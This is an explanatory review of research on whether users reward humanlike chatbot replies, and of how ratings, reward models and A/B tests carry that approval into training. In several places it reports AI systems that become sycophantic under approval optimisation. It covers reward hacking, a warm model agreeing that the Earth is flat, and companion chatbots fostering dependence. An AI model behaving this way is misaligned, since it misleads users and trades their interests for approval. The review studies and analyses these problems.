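# Whether users reward humanlike AI replies, and how that reward shapes the models

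## Humanlike replies, user signals and how a rating reaches a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of human writing to continue a text. This alone makes a model a poor assistant, so companies train it further, largely on signs of what people approve of, such as which of two replies they pick, whether they press a thumbs-up and whether they come back the next day. Many of the resulting replies sound like a person. They use "I" and include apologies, expressions of delight at a question and sometimes claims to have a feeling. Researchers call such replies anthropomorphic, or humanlike. The worry is that people reward humanlike replies and that training on those rewards produces more of them, whether or not anyone wanted that. Testing this idea requires knowing what "humanlike" covers and how people's reactions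 are used to train a model.

### What "humanlike" covers

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) contrasts two chatbot answers to a question about the capital of Malawi. One is plain, "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe," and the other is friendly, "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." An invented third answer is "Lilongwe! I love this one, and I've missed our geography chats." All three give the same fact. The friendly answer changes the tone and also sounds less confident, since "pretty sure" is weaker than a flat statement. In the invented answer, the chatbot claims a feeling and treats the user as an old acquaintance.

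Suppose the user adds that they think Malawi's capital is Blantyre. "Correct, it is Blantyre" would be cold, agreeable and wrong, while "So close! It's Lilongwe" would be warm but would disagree. Tone, warmth, bids for a relationship, claims of an inner life and agreement can vary independently, but they tend to occur together, and studies often measure several of them at once.

Humanlike tone is how much a text reads like something a particular person would say. HumT, a measure by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so "Hello!" scores above zero and a string of computer code scores below. HumT uses only the first 300 characters and does not consider whether claims about the speaker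 are true.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth, a narrower concept, as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent, with friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability as the signs. In chatbot output, HumT scores correlated at 0.87 with a measure of social closeness but at only 0.45 with a measure of warmth, so warmth accounts for about a fifth of the variation in tone. The gap between the two correlations is unlikely to be a measurement artifact, because all of these scores come from GPT-2 by the same method, and the closeness and warmth scales even share some of their reference words ("friend" at one end, "stranger" at the other).

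*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest classification of the cues. It draws on 395 outputs from 50 news stories, social media posts and papers in which somebody had described a system as humanlike or harmful, and sorts the wording into 19 types of expression. These include expressions of emotion, vulnerability, embodiment, intention, morality and a right to privacy. Five broader "lenses" help readers spot text that suggests internal states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy, or skill at communicating.

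The taxonomy also includes denials of being human. "I'm just a language model!" can make a system seem more like a person because it suggests that the system can assess itself, so adding a disclaimer doesn't reliably make a reply less humanlike. Humanlike replies can also be unpleasant. The taxonomy covers both Microsoft's Bing Chat asking a user "Why are you so stubborn?" and a companion app declaring its love, which users would presumably not reward equally. DeVrio and colleagues group warmth, compliance and agreement with the user under one type, "(dis)agreeableness", which is reasonable for cataloguing cues but makes it harder to find out which of them people like. The cases are ones that struck somebody as odd or troubling, so the taxonomy shows the range of humanlike language but not how common each kind is.

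*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots behave in humanlike ways. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024, and other models labelled the replies for 14 behaviours. These included claims to be a person, have a body or have internal states, as well as empathy, validation and other ways of building a relationship with the user. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half the messages of all four systems. Everyday humanlike replies therefore seem closer to the friendly answer about Malawi than to the invented one.

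Sorting single phrases is harder than these lists suggest. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people to mark what seemed humanlike in 700 short chatbot outputs, with two people per output. At least one of the two saw feelings or opinions in 46% of the outputs, social skills in 42%, cognitive abilities in 40%, a sense of self in 38% and physical actions in 18%. These figures are generous, since one person's impression was enough. The categories also overlap heavily. For example, "I'm sorry" conveys an emotion, empathy for the user and a sense of self. Still, people do distinguish between some of these qualities. In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) analysed how 373 participants perceived text-based chatbots and found that the capacity to feel and desire was one dimension and warmth was another, grouped with competence and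 morality under personality.

Relationship-seeking is behaviour that builds a bond with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) use the term to cover both personality, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Participants in such a study like or dislike the whole combination, so their reactions can't be attributed separately to the claimed feelings or the bond-building.

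### Agreement is a separate matter

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is the property most often confused with a friendly manner. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses almost arithmetical definitions.

When a model agrees with a user's claim, the agreement is sycophantic if the claim is false and genuine if it is true. Exaggerated praise of the user ("You are fantastic") counts as sycophantic praise regardless of the model's answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also separates agreement from praise, since a model can do either without the other.

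These definitions require a known correct answer, which doesn't exist when a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore drops the requirement that the answer be false. It counts a reply as sycophantic if affirming the user displaced independent judgment or a correction that was due. Under this test, warmth, politeness and appropriate empathy are not sycophantic on their own.

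Varying a chatbot's manner and its agreement separately changes what an experiment can find. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either moved towards the user's opinion or stayed balanced. Moving towards the user's opinion lowered perceived authenticity and trust when the chatbot was complimentary, but raised both when it was neutral. A study that combined compliments and agreement in a single "sycophantic" condition would have shown the first effect but not the second, which is more worrying.

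Warmth can be separated from agreement with false claims, but the two are not independent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on replies rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When a sad user said that the Earth is flat, a warm model offered sympathy and agreed. Part of the reason may be that the warm style included "validating language", since validating a feeling can easily lead to validating a claim.

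### Three kinds of signal

Preference data record which of two or more replies a person, or sometimes an AI model, preferred. Much of this data comes from people paid by a company or university to compare replies. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky collected a small set using workers from the online platform Prolific. For each of 500 prompts, three workers chose between two replies and could add a comment, and the majority choice counted. Among larger collections, one public set holds votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, at about 14,000 internet addresses. Another, PRISM, holds the choices of 1,500 participants across 75 countries. In UltraFeedback, another widely used set, an AI model supplied the ratings.

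Comparisons are useful because both replies answer the same prompt, so a hard question does not count against either. But they differ from ordinary use, because the annotator usually has no stake in the answer and moves on after a reply or two. Kirk and colleagues point out that models learn to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people go on to use them for months. Humanlike behaviour is especially easy to miss when annotators judge only opening replies. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues found in simulated conversations that, for most such behaviours, more than half of first appearances came in the second to fifth turn.

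User feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a heart emoji, comes from people using the product with a real question, so it reflects needs that an annotator can only guess at. A thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that the company had withdrawn. But users rate a single reply without an alternative to compare it with, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't include a reason. Only some users leave ratings, and they may do so before they know whether the advice was good.

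Engagement signals measure how people use a chatbot rather than what they think of it. They include conversation length and retention, the share of users still active after a set number of days. Users don't give these signals deliberately. The company collects them from its logs over hours or weeks, and they cover users who never give feedback as well as those who do. They don't show whether users were satisfied, because a long conversation may mean that the user enjoyed it or that the chatbot took many attempts to answer, and a person may return out of habit, need or affection.

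### From a choice to a reward

A company with a few hundred thousand recorded choices still cannot ask a person about every reply that a model produces in training. So it fits a reward model: a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number, which is meant to predict human approval. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, then

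P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. If the gap is zero, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. As the gap grows in A's favour, the probability that A is chosen approaches 1. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

Inverting the formula gives the gap for a win rate p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)). If friendly replies beat plain ones 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. A 75% win rate would give about 1.10. Only gaps matter, since adding ten points to every reply's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Gaps also add up. If a friendly opening adds 0.20 to a reply's score and a clearer layout adds another 0.20, a reply with both has a lead of 0.40 over one with neither and should win about 60% of the time.

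A gap of 0.20 means the friendly reply is chosen 55% of the time, but different patterns of preference can produce that figure. Everyone might lean slightly towards the friendly reply, or nine people in ten might be indifferent while the tenth picks it every time. A reward model that receives no information about who chose will learn the same gap in both cases. It also doesn't receive the reasons for the choices. If annotators prefer a reply because it is clearer, and clear replies in the data also tend to be chatty, the model can learn to reward chattiness as well.

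A company can use a reward model in two ways. It can have the chatbot draft several replies, score them with the reward model, and send only the best to the user or into the next round of training examples. Or it can optimise the chatbot directly by reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's description of this process, the model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. Without a constraint of this kind, optimisation can turn a preference as small as 0.20 into a marked change of style, or lead to replies that score well but help nobody, a problem known as reward hacking.

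Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky used it to make a model less humanlike, with just 500 pairs in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score. The same method can make a model's tone more or less humanlike, depending on which choices it is trained on.

Developers rarely train a model on user approval alone. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its own written rules alongside whether users like a response, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The same user preference for friendly replies may therefore have little effect in one training run and a large effect in the next.

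### Selection at release

User approval can also shape chatbots without being used in training. Before a release, companies often run A/B tests, giving randomly chosen users different finished versions and comparing how they behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and "usage patterns", an unspecific phrase that could include engagement signals.

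User approval can select a humanlike model even when no user ratings were used in training. Suppose two candidate models are equally accurate, but one is chattier because the people who wrote its example answers happened to write that way. If users give the chattier model more thumbs-up and the company releases it for that reason, the next version will probably start from it. Models always vary in ways that allow such selection. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) observe in *All Too Human?* that developers add some humanlike cues deliberately, such as a name or a voice, while others appear because the training text consists largely of people describing human lives.

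An A/B test is less precise than a reward model because it compares whole versions and cannot separate the effect of tone from that of other changes. It is also only one of OpenAI's checks, alongside automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on trials by staff. But OpenAI runs these tests repeatedly. By May 2025 it had made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and it tested many smaller adjustments separately before combining them.

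The two routes can act on the same model. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs data to the training rewards and then looked at users' reactions again in the A/B test. Such a test offers little protection against a model that has learned to please, because the users judging the release reward the same thing that the training did.

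## Three views of what user approval does

The importance of training models on user approval depends on what people approve of and whether their approval reflects what they need. Researchers and companies have defended three positions. The first is that people favour social warmth when they judge a chatbot briefly, so training on their judgments produces relationship-seeking models. The second is that most people prefer machines that sound like machines, and that chatbots became chatty for other reasons. The third is that users' reactions are the best training target available, and that warmth is part of what users rightly value.

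### Brief approval breeds warmth

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, start from the observation that people treat a technology socially if it gives social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and seems to speak for itself rather than pass on someone else's words. It doesn't have to be clever or pass for human. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by following fixed rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

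Social contact is also rewarding. The brain responds to being liked or understood much as it responds to material rewards, and in experiments from the 1990s people preferred computers that flattered them and became more similar to them over time. Users can therefore rate a warm reply higher than an equally useful plain one, and training then makes warm replies more common. Kirk and colleagues think this has already happened with sycophancy, which they describe as a by-product of training models to maximise approval.

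Any harm from such replies would come long after the rating. For example, a year of talking to something that always agrees might make people worse at handling conflict with one another. Most research on how people respond to computers would also miss such harm, because it relies on single sessions.

The most original part of the argument is that when exchanges go on for months, the model can influence both a person's goals and their feedback. Standard methods treat the goals as fixed before the conversation starts, so the model's task is to learn them and the feedback shows how well it has done. Suppose someone starts using a chatbot for recipes, comes to enjoy the company and after three months wants a daily chat more than help with cooking. Their ratings go up, but they are now rating companionship rather than recipes, and they may be less critical because they have grown fond of the chatbot.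 Their approval is then no longer an independent check on the model. Kirk and colleagues expect this problem to grow as chatbots remember more about each user and carry out more tasks for them, since both make a particular chatbot harder to replace.

This can happen without anyone intending it, but some companies have a reason to encourage it. The chief executive of Replika, a popular companion app, asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is "always there for you" and "never criticises you". Kirk and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that users of Character.AI, which hosts AI companions, spent four times as long on it as people did on ChatGPT, so a company choosing between models by time spent would have picked the companion.

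Kirk and colleagues accept that AI companions can ease loneliness, and they suggest that a well-designed system could help people become more like the person they want to be. This might sometimes mean making help slightly harder to get, so that users keep their own skills. But they worry that users' immediate ratings do not reflect their later interests, whether their choices are still their own, or their friendships with other people.

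The argument depends on the claim that people favour warmth in brief exchanges, which is uncertain. If annotators prefer plain replies, the same training will make models plainer. Even if people do favour warmth, their approval may not push models towards ever more of it. Kirk and colleagues themselves mention the "uncanny valley", the idea that people like a robot to resemble a human only up to a point, beyond which it unsettles them. Approval could therefore favour a moderately warm model over a very warm one.

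### Most people want a plain machine

The objection to humanlike computers is much older than ChatGPT. In *Beyond intelligent machines* (1993), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that users want a sense of direct and immediate control over a computer, which they don't have with people. A colleague may misunderstand a request or need persuading, and someone who wants to delete a file wants neither. Shneiderman also thought imitating people was unambitious, because an electronic butler could at best do what a butler does, while other software let people do things nobody had done before.

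In *A nonanthropomorphic style guide* (1993), Shneiderman called the habit of giving technology human qualities the "Humpty Dumpty syndrome". He feared it would mislead and confuse users and weaken their sense of their own humanity. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the point with three ways for a program to introduce a quiz. "This is a multiple choice exercise" describes the task, "You will be answering some questions" addresses the user, and "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions" presents the program as a person. People who share Shneiderman's view can also point to a series of failed products with personalities, from a bank machine called Tillie the Teller to Clippy, Microsoft's talking paperclip.

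Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky apply the objection to language models. They expected users to prefer a less humanlike tone because it is more efficient and more honest, and some of their annotators gave the same reasons unprompted. Phrases like "happy to help" add words without adding information. A chatbot that says it can imagine the feeling of sun on skin is claiming an ability it doesn't have, and one annotator disliked an apology because the system could not be sorry. A developer could fix the inefficiency by cutting pleasantries and still leave false claims about feelings in place.

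If people don't want this style, its spread needs another explanation. Cheng and colleagues suggest three:

- Designers assumed that users wanted friendliness. Much research on giving models personalities and good manners starts from this assumption without testing it.
- The later stages of training added it. Chatbot replies sound more human than ordinary web text, which makes up most of what models first learn from, so the tone probably comes from what developers do afterwards.
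- Benchmarks reward it. In RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, chat makes up a quarter of the total score, and the answers marked as correct in that part are the more humanlike ones. One of them opens with "Sure, I can help with that!" and beats a reply that simply answers the question.

The second explanation does not rule out user approval as a cause. Those later stages include training on people's choices between replies, the process Kirk and colleagues suspect, and a comparison with web text cannot separate its effect from that of the other stages. Some humanlike cues may also come from the original training text, as Akbulut and colleagues observed.

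Some objections to humanlike chatbots are about what companies ought to build, so data on user preferences can't settle them. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) lists deception, overreliance and exploitative relationships among the concerns in the literature. Cheng and colleagues add that humanlike chatbot text tends to read as feminine and low in status, and they worry that millions of such replies reinforce an old stereotype of the female assistant.

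This position allows for exceptions. People prefer a more humanlike reply to a greeting, where the plain alternative might be "State your query", and more empathetic language when they want emotional support. Cheng and colleagues regard greetings as fairly rare. The exceptions limit their case more if more people use chatbots for company. The datasets they studied cover mainly general-purpose models.

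### Users are the best judges

Developers who defend training on users' reactions see paid annotators as the main problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at Meta, argues that annotators follow researchers' guidelines, so a model trained on their choices learns what the researchers thought users should want. Users have other goals and values. Han and colleagues want models to give users "utility, delight, and trust", and they see no reason to treat delight as less genuine than the qualities in the guidelines.

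Han and colleagues propose training partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, as recommendation systems have long learned from clicks and likes. They chose hearts because users leave enough of them to train on, their meaning is clear, and people who give more hearts are more likely to keep using the product. They don't claim that a heart measures satisfaction directly, and they warn that hearts alone would mostly capture a positive tone. They combine the hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one.

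In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) regard engagement as the purpose of a chatbot app that people open to enjoy themselves. Most of them worked at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They add that annotators find it hard to judge which reply is more engaging, and that paying them to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, while users show what engages them for free by continuing to talk and coming back.

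The two companies would sometimes reward different replies. Meta's users often give a heart as a conversation ends, so a friendly goodbye scores well. One of the methods that Irvine and colleagues used would penalize the same goodbye, because it counts the last reply before the user leaves as a failure. The measure of "what users want" therefore depends on which reaction somebody at the company chooses to count, and that choice brings back some of the researchers' judgment that Han and colleagues hoped to remove.

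The claim that warmth is a real benefit draws on research into companionship. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Replika's user base grew by 35% during the COVID pandemic, when many people were cut off from friends and family. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) notes that outsiders often find relationships with chatbots strange, while many people in them find solace and entertainment. A defender of user feedback would argue that the outsiders' discomfort should not decide whether warmth is a benefit.

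Users may get more than enjoyment from humanlike replies. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, reports that AI companions reduced loneliness in some settings and that feeling heard helped explain the effect. If so, removing a chatbot's attentive manner would make it less helpful. But a chatbot can be attentive without claiming to have missed the user, so this finding supports warmth and responsiveness more than invented feelings. *Tool or Companion?*, another review, also finds short-term relief from loneliness, but it describes reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm as well.

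*The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (Peter, Riemer and West, 2025) describes possible benefits well beyond companionship. It reviews research suggesting that recent models match or outdo most people at writing persuasively and empathetically. *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025) gives examples of how such abilities could be useful. A chatbot that adapts to a reader's level could make legal or public health information easier to follow. One that plays a role well could tutor students by asking questions instead of handing over answers. A persuasive one could talk people out of conspiracy theories or encourage them to give to charity.

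But the three do not side with the companies. They coined the term "anthropomorphic seduction" for the appeal of these systems, and they fear that a trusted companion could casually recommend products or draw out private information. They want chatbots rated for how humanlike they are, much as films are given age ratings. In University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), West says that companion apps might relieve loneliness but that critics have accused the seductive ones of exploiting it. The same skills produce both the benefits and the dangers, so a high user rating could reflect either.

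### The questions that divide them

Five questions separate these positions, and each position depends on different answers.

| Question | Brief approval breeds warmth | Most people want a plain machine | Users are the best judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people rate humanlike replies higher? | Yes, at least in brief exchanges | No, with exceptions such as greetings | Yes, where they want company or support |
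| Does the preference last and serve them? | No, it fades or does them no good | There is little preference to last | Yes |
| Does optimising for approval change models? | Yes, towards seeking relationships | Yes, towards plainer replies | Yes, towards what users value |
| Are ratings the main cause of humanlike behaviour? | They must be a large part of it | No | Any answer will do |
| Is the result reward hacking? | Yes | No, since the style doesn't win approval | Only in excess, and developers can limit it |

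The opposing answers to the first question could each be right about different people. Meta's users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, often in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing. Suppose nine users in ten prefer plain replies and never press the heart, while the tenth wants a friend and presses it often. A survey would find that most users prefer plain replies, but a model trained on the hearts would become more humanlike. So it matters whose approval a company collects, as well as what the average user prefers.

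Kirk and colleagues and the engineers at Meta could agree that users like warmth and that training on their reactions produces more of it, but they would still disagree about whether that is good for the users. To settle this, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and measure their wellbeing as well as their enjoyment. Enjoyment alone would not prove harm if it faded or benefit if it held steady. The excitement of a new friendship, for example, fades while the friendship goes on doing people good.

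The question about causes matters most for deciding what to do. If ratings are a large part of why models sound humanlike, changing how companies collect and weigh them should make models less so. If the style comes mainly from the training text or designers' instructions, a company could stop using ratings and see little difference.

Whether the result is reward hacking depends partly on what the model is for. An hour-long conversation with a fictional character is close to what Irvine and colleagues set out to achieve. Kirk and colleagues care about the user's long-term wellbeing, so they could count the same conversation as "social reward hacking" if it replaced an evening with friends.

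## Whether people rate humanlike replies higher

The largest collection of evidence slightly favors less humanlike replies. Results from smaller studies vary. People planning a trip gave the highest ratings to a chatbot with a moderate personality, while three-quarters of the people in a ten-country survey wanted chatbots to be more humanlike. Older adults in Singapore were less willing to use a companion the more human it seemed. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "humanlike" to describe different things, including sentence style, personality and response speed.

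### How HumT scores a reply

Cheng and colleagues built HumT to measure tone in far more replies than people could read. It compares the probability GPT-2 assigns to the start of a reply, roughly the first 50 words, after "He said" or "She said" with the probability of the same words after "It said". Each probability is an average over 100 repetitions, which reduces noise.

For a reply s, the score is

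HumT(s) = ln( [P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)] / P("It said" + s) )

If the reply is "Hello!", GPT-2 compares "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" with "It said Hello!". People say hello and objects rarely do, so the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom. Suppose the two human versions together were three times as probable as the "It said" version. The score would be ln 3, or about 1.10. If a string of code were only half as probable after the human openings, its score would be ln 0.5, or about −0.69. (Both ratios are invented for illustration.)

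HumT detects more than friendliness. "I think pro-lifers are misguided" and "You can call me Claude" both score above zero. Scores tend to be higher for texts with warm words and many pronouns, especially "I", and lower for texts with analytical language and long words.

To check the measure, four students judged whether each of 120 texts seemed to come from a humanlike source. They largely agreed, and the texts they considered humanlike scored higher on average. But the students already knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human.

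### What the preference datasets show

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five preference datasets with more than 400,000 examples in total. In all five, the replies that people or AI raters preferred had lower average scores than the rejected replies to the same prompts. The gap was largest in PRISM, where the preferred replies averaged about 0.04 and the rejected replies about 0.08. Undoing the logarithms gives 1.04 and 1.08, so the preferred replies were about 4% less humanlike. When Cheng and colleagues report these averages, they give 0.08 for the preferred replies, which would reverse the finding. This looks like a slip, because they conclude in the next sentence that the preferred replies were less humanlike, in line with the rest of the paper.

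The 4% is a difference in average tone and doesn't measure how often the less humanlike reply won. It could result from a slight preference in most pairs or a strong preference in a few. The reward gap that a reward model would learn depends on win rates, so it can't be calculated from the 4%.

Cheng and colleagues rule out several other explanations for the gap. Differences between prompts can't explain it, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. It isn't due to a few unusual topics either. When the team sorted the Chatbot Arena prompts into ten topics, the preferred replies were less humanlike in every topic, although the difference for maths questions was not statistically significant. Replies about life advice and creative writing were more humanlike overall, but the preferred replies were still less humanlike than the rejected ones. The team also checked in PRISM whether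 some groups, such as women, preferred a warmer tone, and found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

Greetings were the only PRISM topic where the preferred replies were more humanlike. The difference was 3% and not significant, so the data only weakly support treating greetings as an exception.

The agreement between the five datasets is weaker evidence than it seems. An AI model produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so they don't directly show what people like. Cheng and colleagues left Stanford Human Preferences out of their later training work because its texts are not phrased as prompts to a language model, and HH-RLHF because most of its prompts are unsafe. Chatbot Arena and PRISM are the closest to ordinary chatbot use, and both show the same tendency.

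A more serious problem is that the less humanlike reply was often the better answer. Cheng and colleagues print six example pairs, and in most of them the losing reply has an obvious fault besides its tone. When a user asked how to make some code asynchronous, the losing reply was "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the other reply listed ways to do it. Another losing reply, to a question about the model's age, gave it as 30 years old. A third answered a question about legalising cannabis with a nostalgic ramble about Colorado. People could have rejected all three for these faults, whatever they thought of humanlike language.

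In another pair, on whether trans women should compete in women's sports, the losing reply began "I do not have a definitive view on this complex issue." That sentence is cautious and has no warmth, but its first-person wording gave the reply a higher HumT score than the winning one, which described the debate. PRISM contains many questions about contested values, so its larger gap may reflect users' impatience with a chatbot that talks about its own opinions, or its lack of them, more than a dislike of friendliness.

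The age of the models matters too. Most of those in the example pairs, such as Dolly, Koala and the first version of Claude, date from 2023 or earlier. If weak models produced both clumsy small talk and poor answers, people would appear to dislike small talk even if they disliked only the answers. Cheng and colleagues report one comparison that doesn't fit this pattern, in which Claude's replies scored as more humanlike than those of the much weaker GPT-2. But they did not compare replies of equal quality, which would directly separate the effect of tone from that of competence.

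The result also covers only the first 300 characters of each reply. Cheng and colleagues consider this enough to assess tone, and it includes the opening, where phrases like "happy to help" usually appear. But it omits most of a long reply, including any friendly question at the end. And HumT scores each reply separately, so it can't detect a bond that builds up over several turns.

Information density, the amount of useful content per word, is harder to classify. A chatbot that opens with pleasantries takes longer to reach the answer, so people who dislike the delay are objecting to the humanlike style itself. But if people want thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be written formally, the tone may make no difference to them. The preference data fit both explanations. If the second is right, a model could become warmer without losing approval as long as it gave the same information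 just as quickly.

### A direct comparison of two models

Cheng and colleagues also asked workers on Prolific to choose between replies from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and the same model after training to sound less human. The team picked 500 prompts on which the retrained model's reply was noticeably less humanlike. The retrained model won the majority vote on 40% of the prompts and the original won on 36%, with no winner on the rest.

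This difference, 200 wins against 180, is not statistically significant. Two equally popular models would often produce a split that uneven by chance. If the true win rate among decided prompts were the observed 53%, researchers would need about 2,800 decided prompts, rather than 380, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the 53% win rate is accurate, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.11, roughly half the gap for a reply that wins 55% of the time.

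The comparison doesn't isolate tone either. The retrained model learned from pairs in which people or AI raters had preferred the less humanlike reply, so it could also have learned other good qualities from those replies, such as clearer explanations. Cheng and colleagues had trained another version on preferred replies chosen without regard to tone. Comparing the less humanlike model with that version would have been fairer, but the workers compared it with the original model.

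The comments show that people disagreed about the style itself. Some chose the original model because it was "friendly", "personable" or "engaging", while others found it "too friendly". Those who preferred the less humanlike model often called it "less wordy" or "more to the point". One person disliked an AI being patronising and pretending to care about things it couldn't.

Participants also had no personal need for the answers, and the interface made them wait before moving on. These conditions probably encouraged them to compare the content closely, which favours dense replies. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice late at night may care more about its manner.

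A lower HumT score is not always better. Before settling on their training method, Cheng and colleagues tried instructing a model to sound less human. In a separate test on Prolific, people disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic". The wording was awkward, so the test doesn't show that people dislike well-written plain text.

### A trip planner with three personalities

In *Vibe Check* (2025), Rahman and Desai of Northeastern University varied a chatbot's personality while keeping the task the same. They made three versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o by setting the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to low, medium or high. They then had 150 American adults, 50 per version, spend ten minutes planning a one-day trip to New York with the chatbot and rate it afterward.

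The medium version had the highest average on every measure. The table gives averages, except for likeability, where it gives medians.

| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Humanlikeness (out of 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Intention to adopt (out of 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
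| Likeability (out of 5) | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 |

Rahman and Desai describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which ratings rise with personality and then fall. Their results support the rise better than the fall. The medium version scored significantly higher than the low version on all six measures, but it beat the high version only on intelligence and likeability. The high and low versions did not differ significantly on any measure. Personality level accounted for only 4% to 10% of the variation in each rating.

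Rahman and Desai set the low version to be low in agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, so it was not a neutral machine. When they gave personality and aggression questionnaires to chatbots with many different trait settings, the less agreeable ones gave more aggressive answers. Participants clearly preferred the medium version to the low one, perhaps because it was more cooperative, organised and pleasant. However, their comments don't suggest that the low version was openly hostile. They called it "a little flat" and "very robotic".

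The high version divided people. Some found it "great", but one called it exhausting and compared it to "a teenage cheerleader", adding that the personality made the AI less authentic and credible. Since all five traits rose together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the irritation. High extraversion is a plausible cause, since participants rated their own extraversion at only 2.63 out of 5 on average, but their agreeableness at 4.02. A chatbot that was very kind but only moderately outgoing might have done better than any of the three versions.

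People gave better ratings to chatbots whose personality resembled their own. This may help explain why the medium version did best, since most people are not at the extremes on all five traits. But the effect of similarity is hard to separate from the effect of the version. Once Rahman and Desai accounted for which version each person had used, similarity added little to the predictions, and only a borderline result for trust suggested an additional effect.

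Participants in this study rated the medium version as the most humanlike, although its lead over the high version was not statistically significant. Adding personality beyond the medium level did not make the chatbot seem more human, perhaps because an exaggerated personality seemed like an act. The study supports moderate expressiveness, but it provides no evidence that people want a chatbot to seem only moderately human.

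### Preferences in ten countries

The strongest apparent support for humanlike chatbots comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). The team, most of whom work at Google, had 1,100 people in ten countries spend about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o in their own language on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer an AI system that was "more" or "much more" humanlike than the one they had just used.

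The chatbot in this survey had instructions not to claim a body or emotions or to pretend to be human. Participants were therefore asking for more humanlike behavior than a fairly restrained system had offered, and their answers don't show whether they would want more from a very chatty one. People may also like the idea of a humanlike assistant when answering a survey but find the small talk tiresome when they want a recipe.

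Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it responded. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, consciousness, morality or a soul. But 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly in a questionnaire, so people will agree to such descriptions without thinking of them unprompted.

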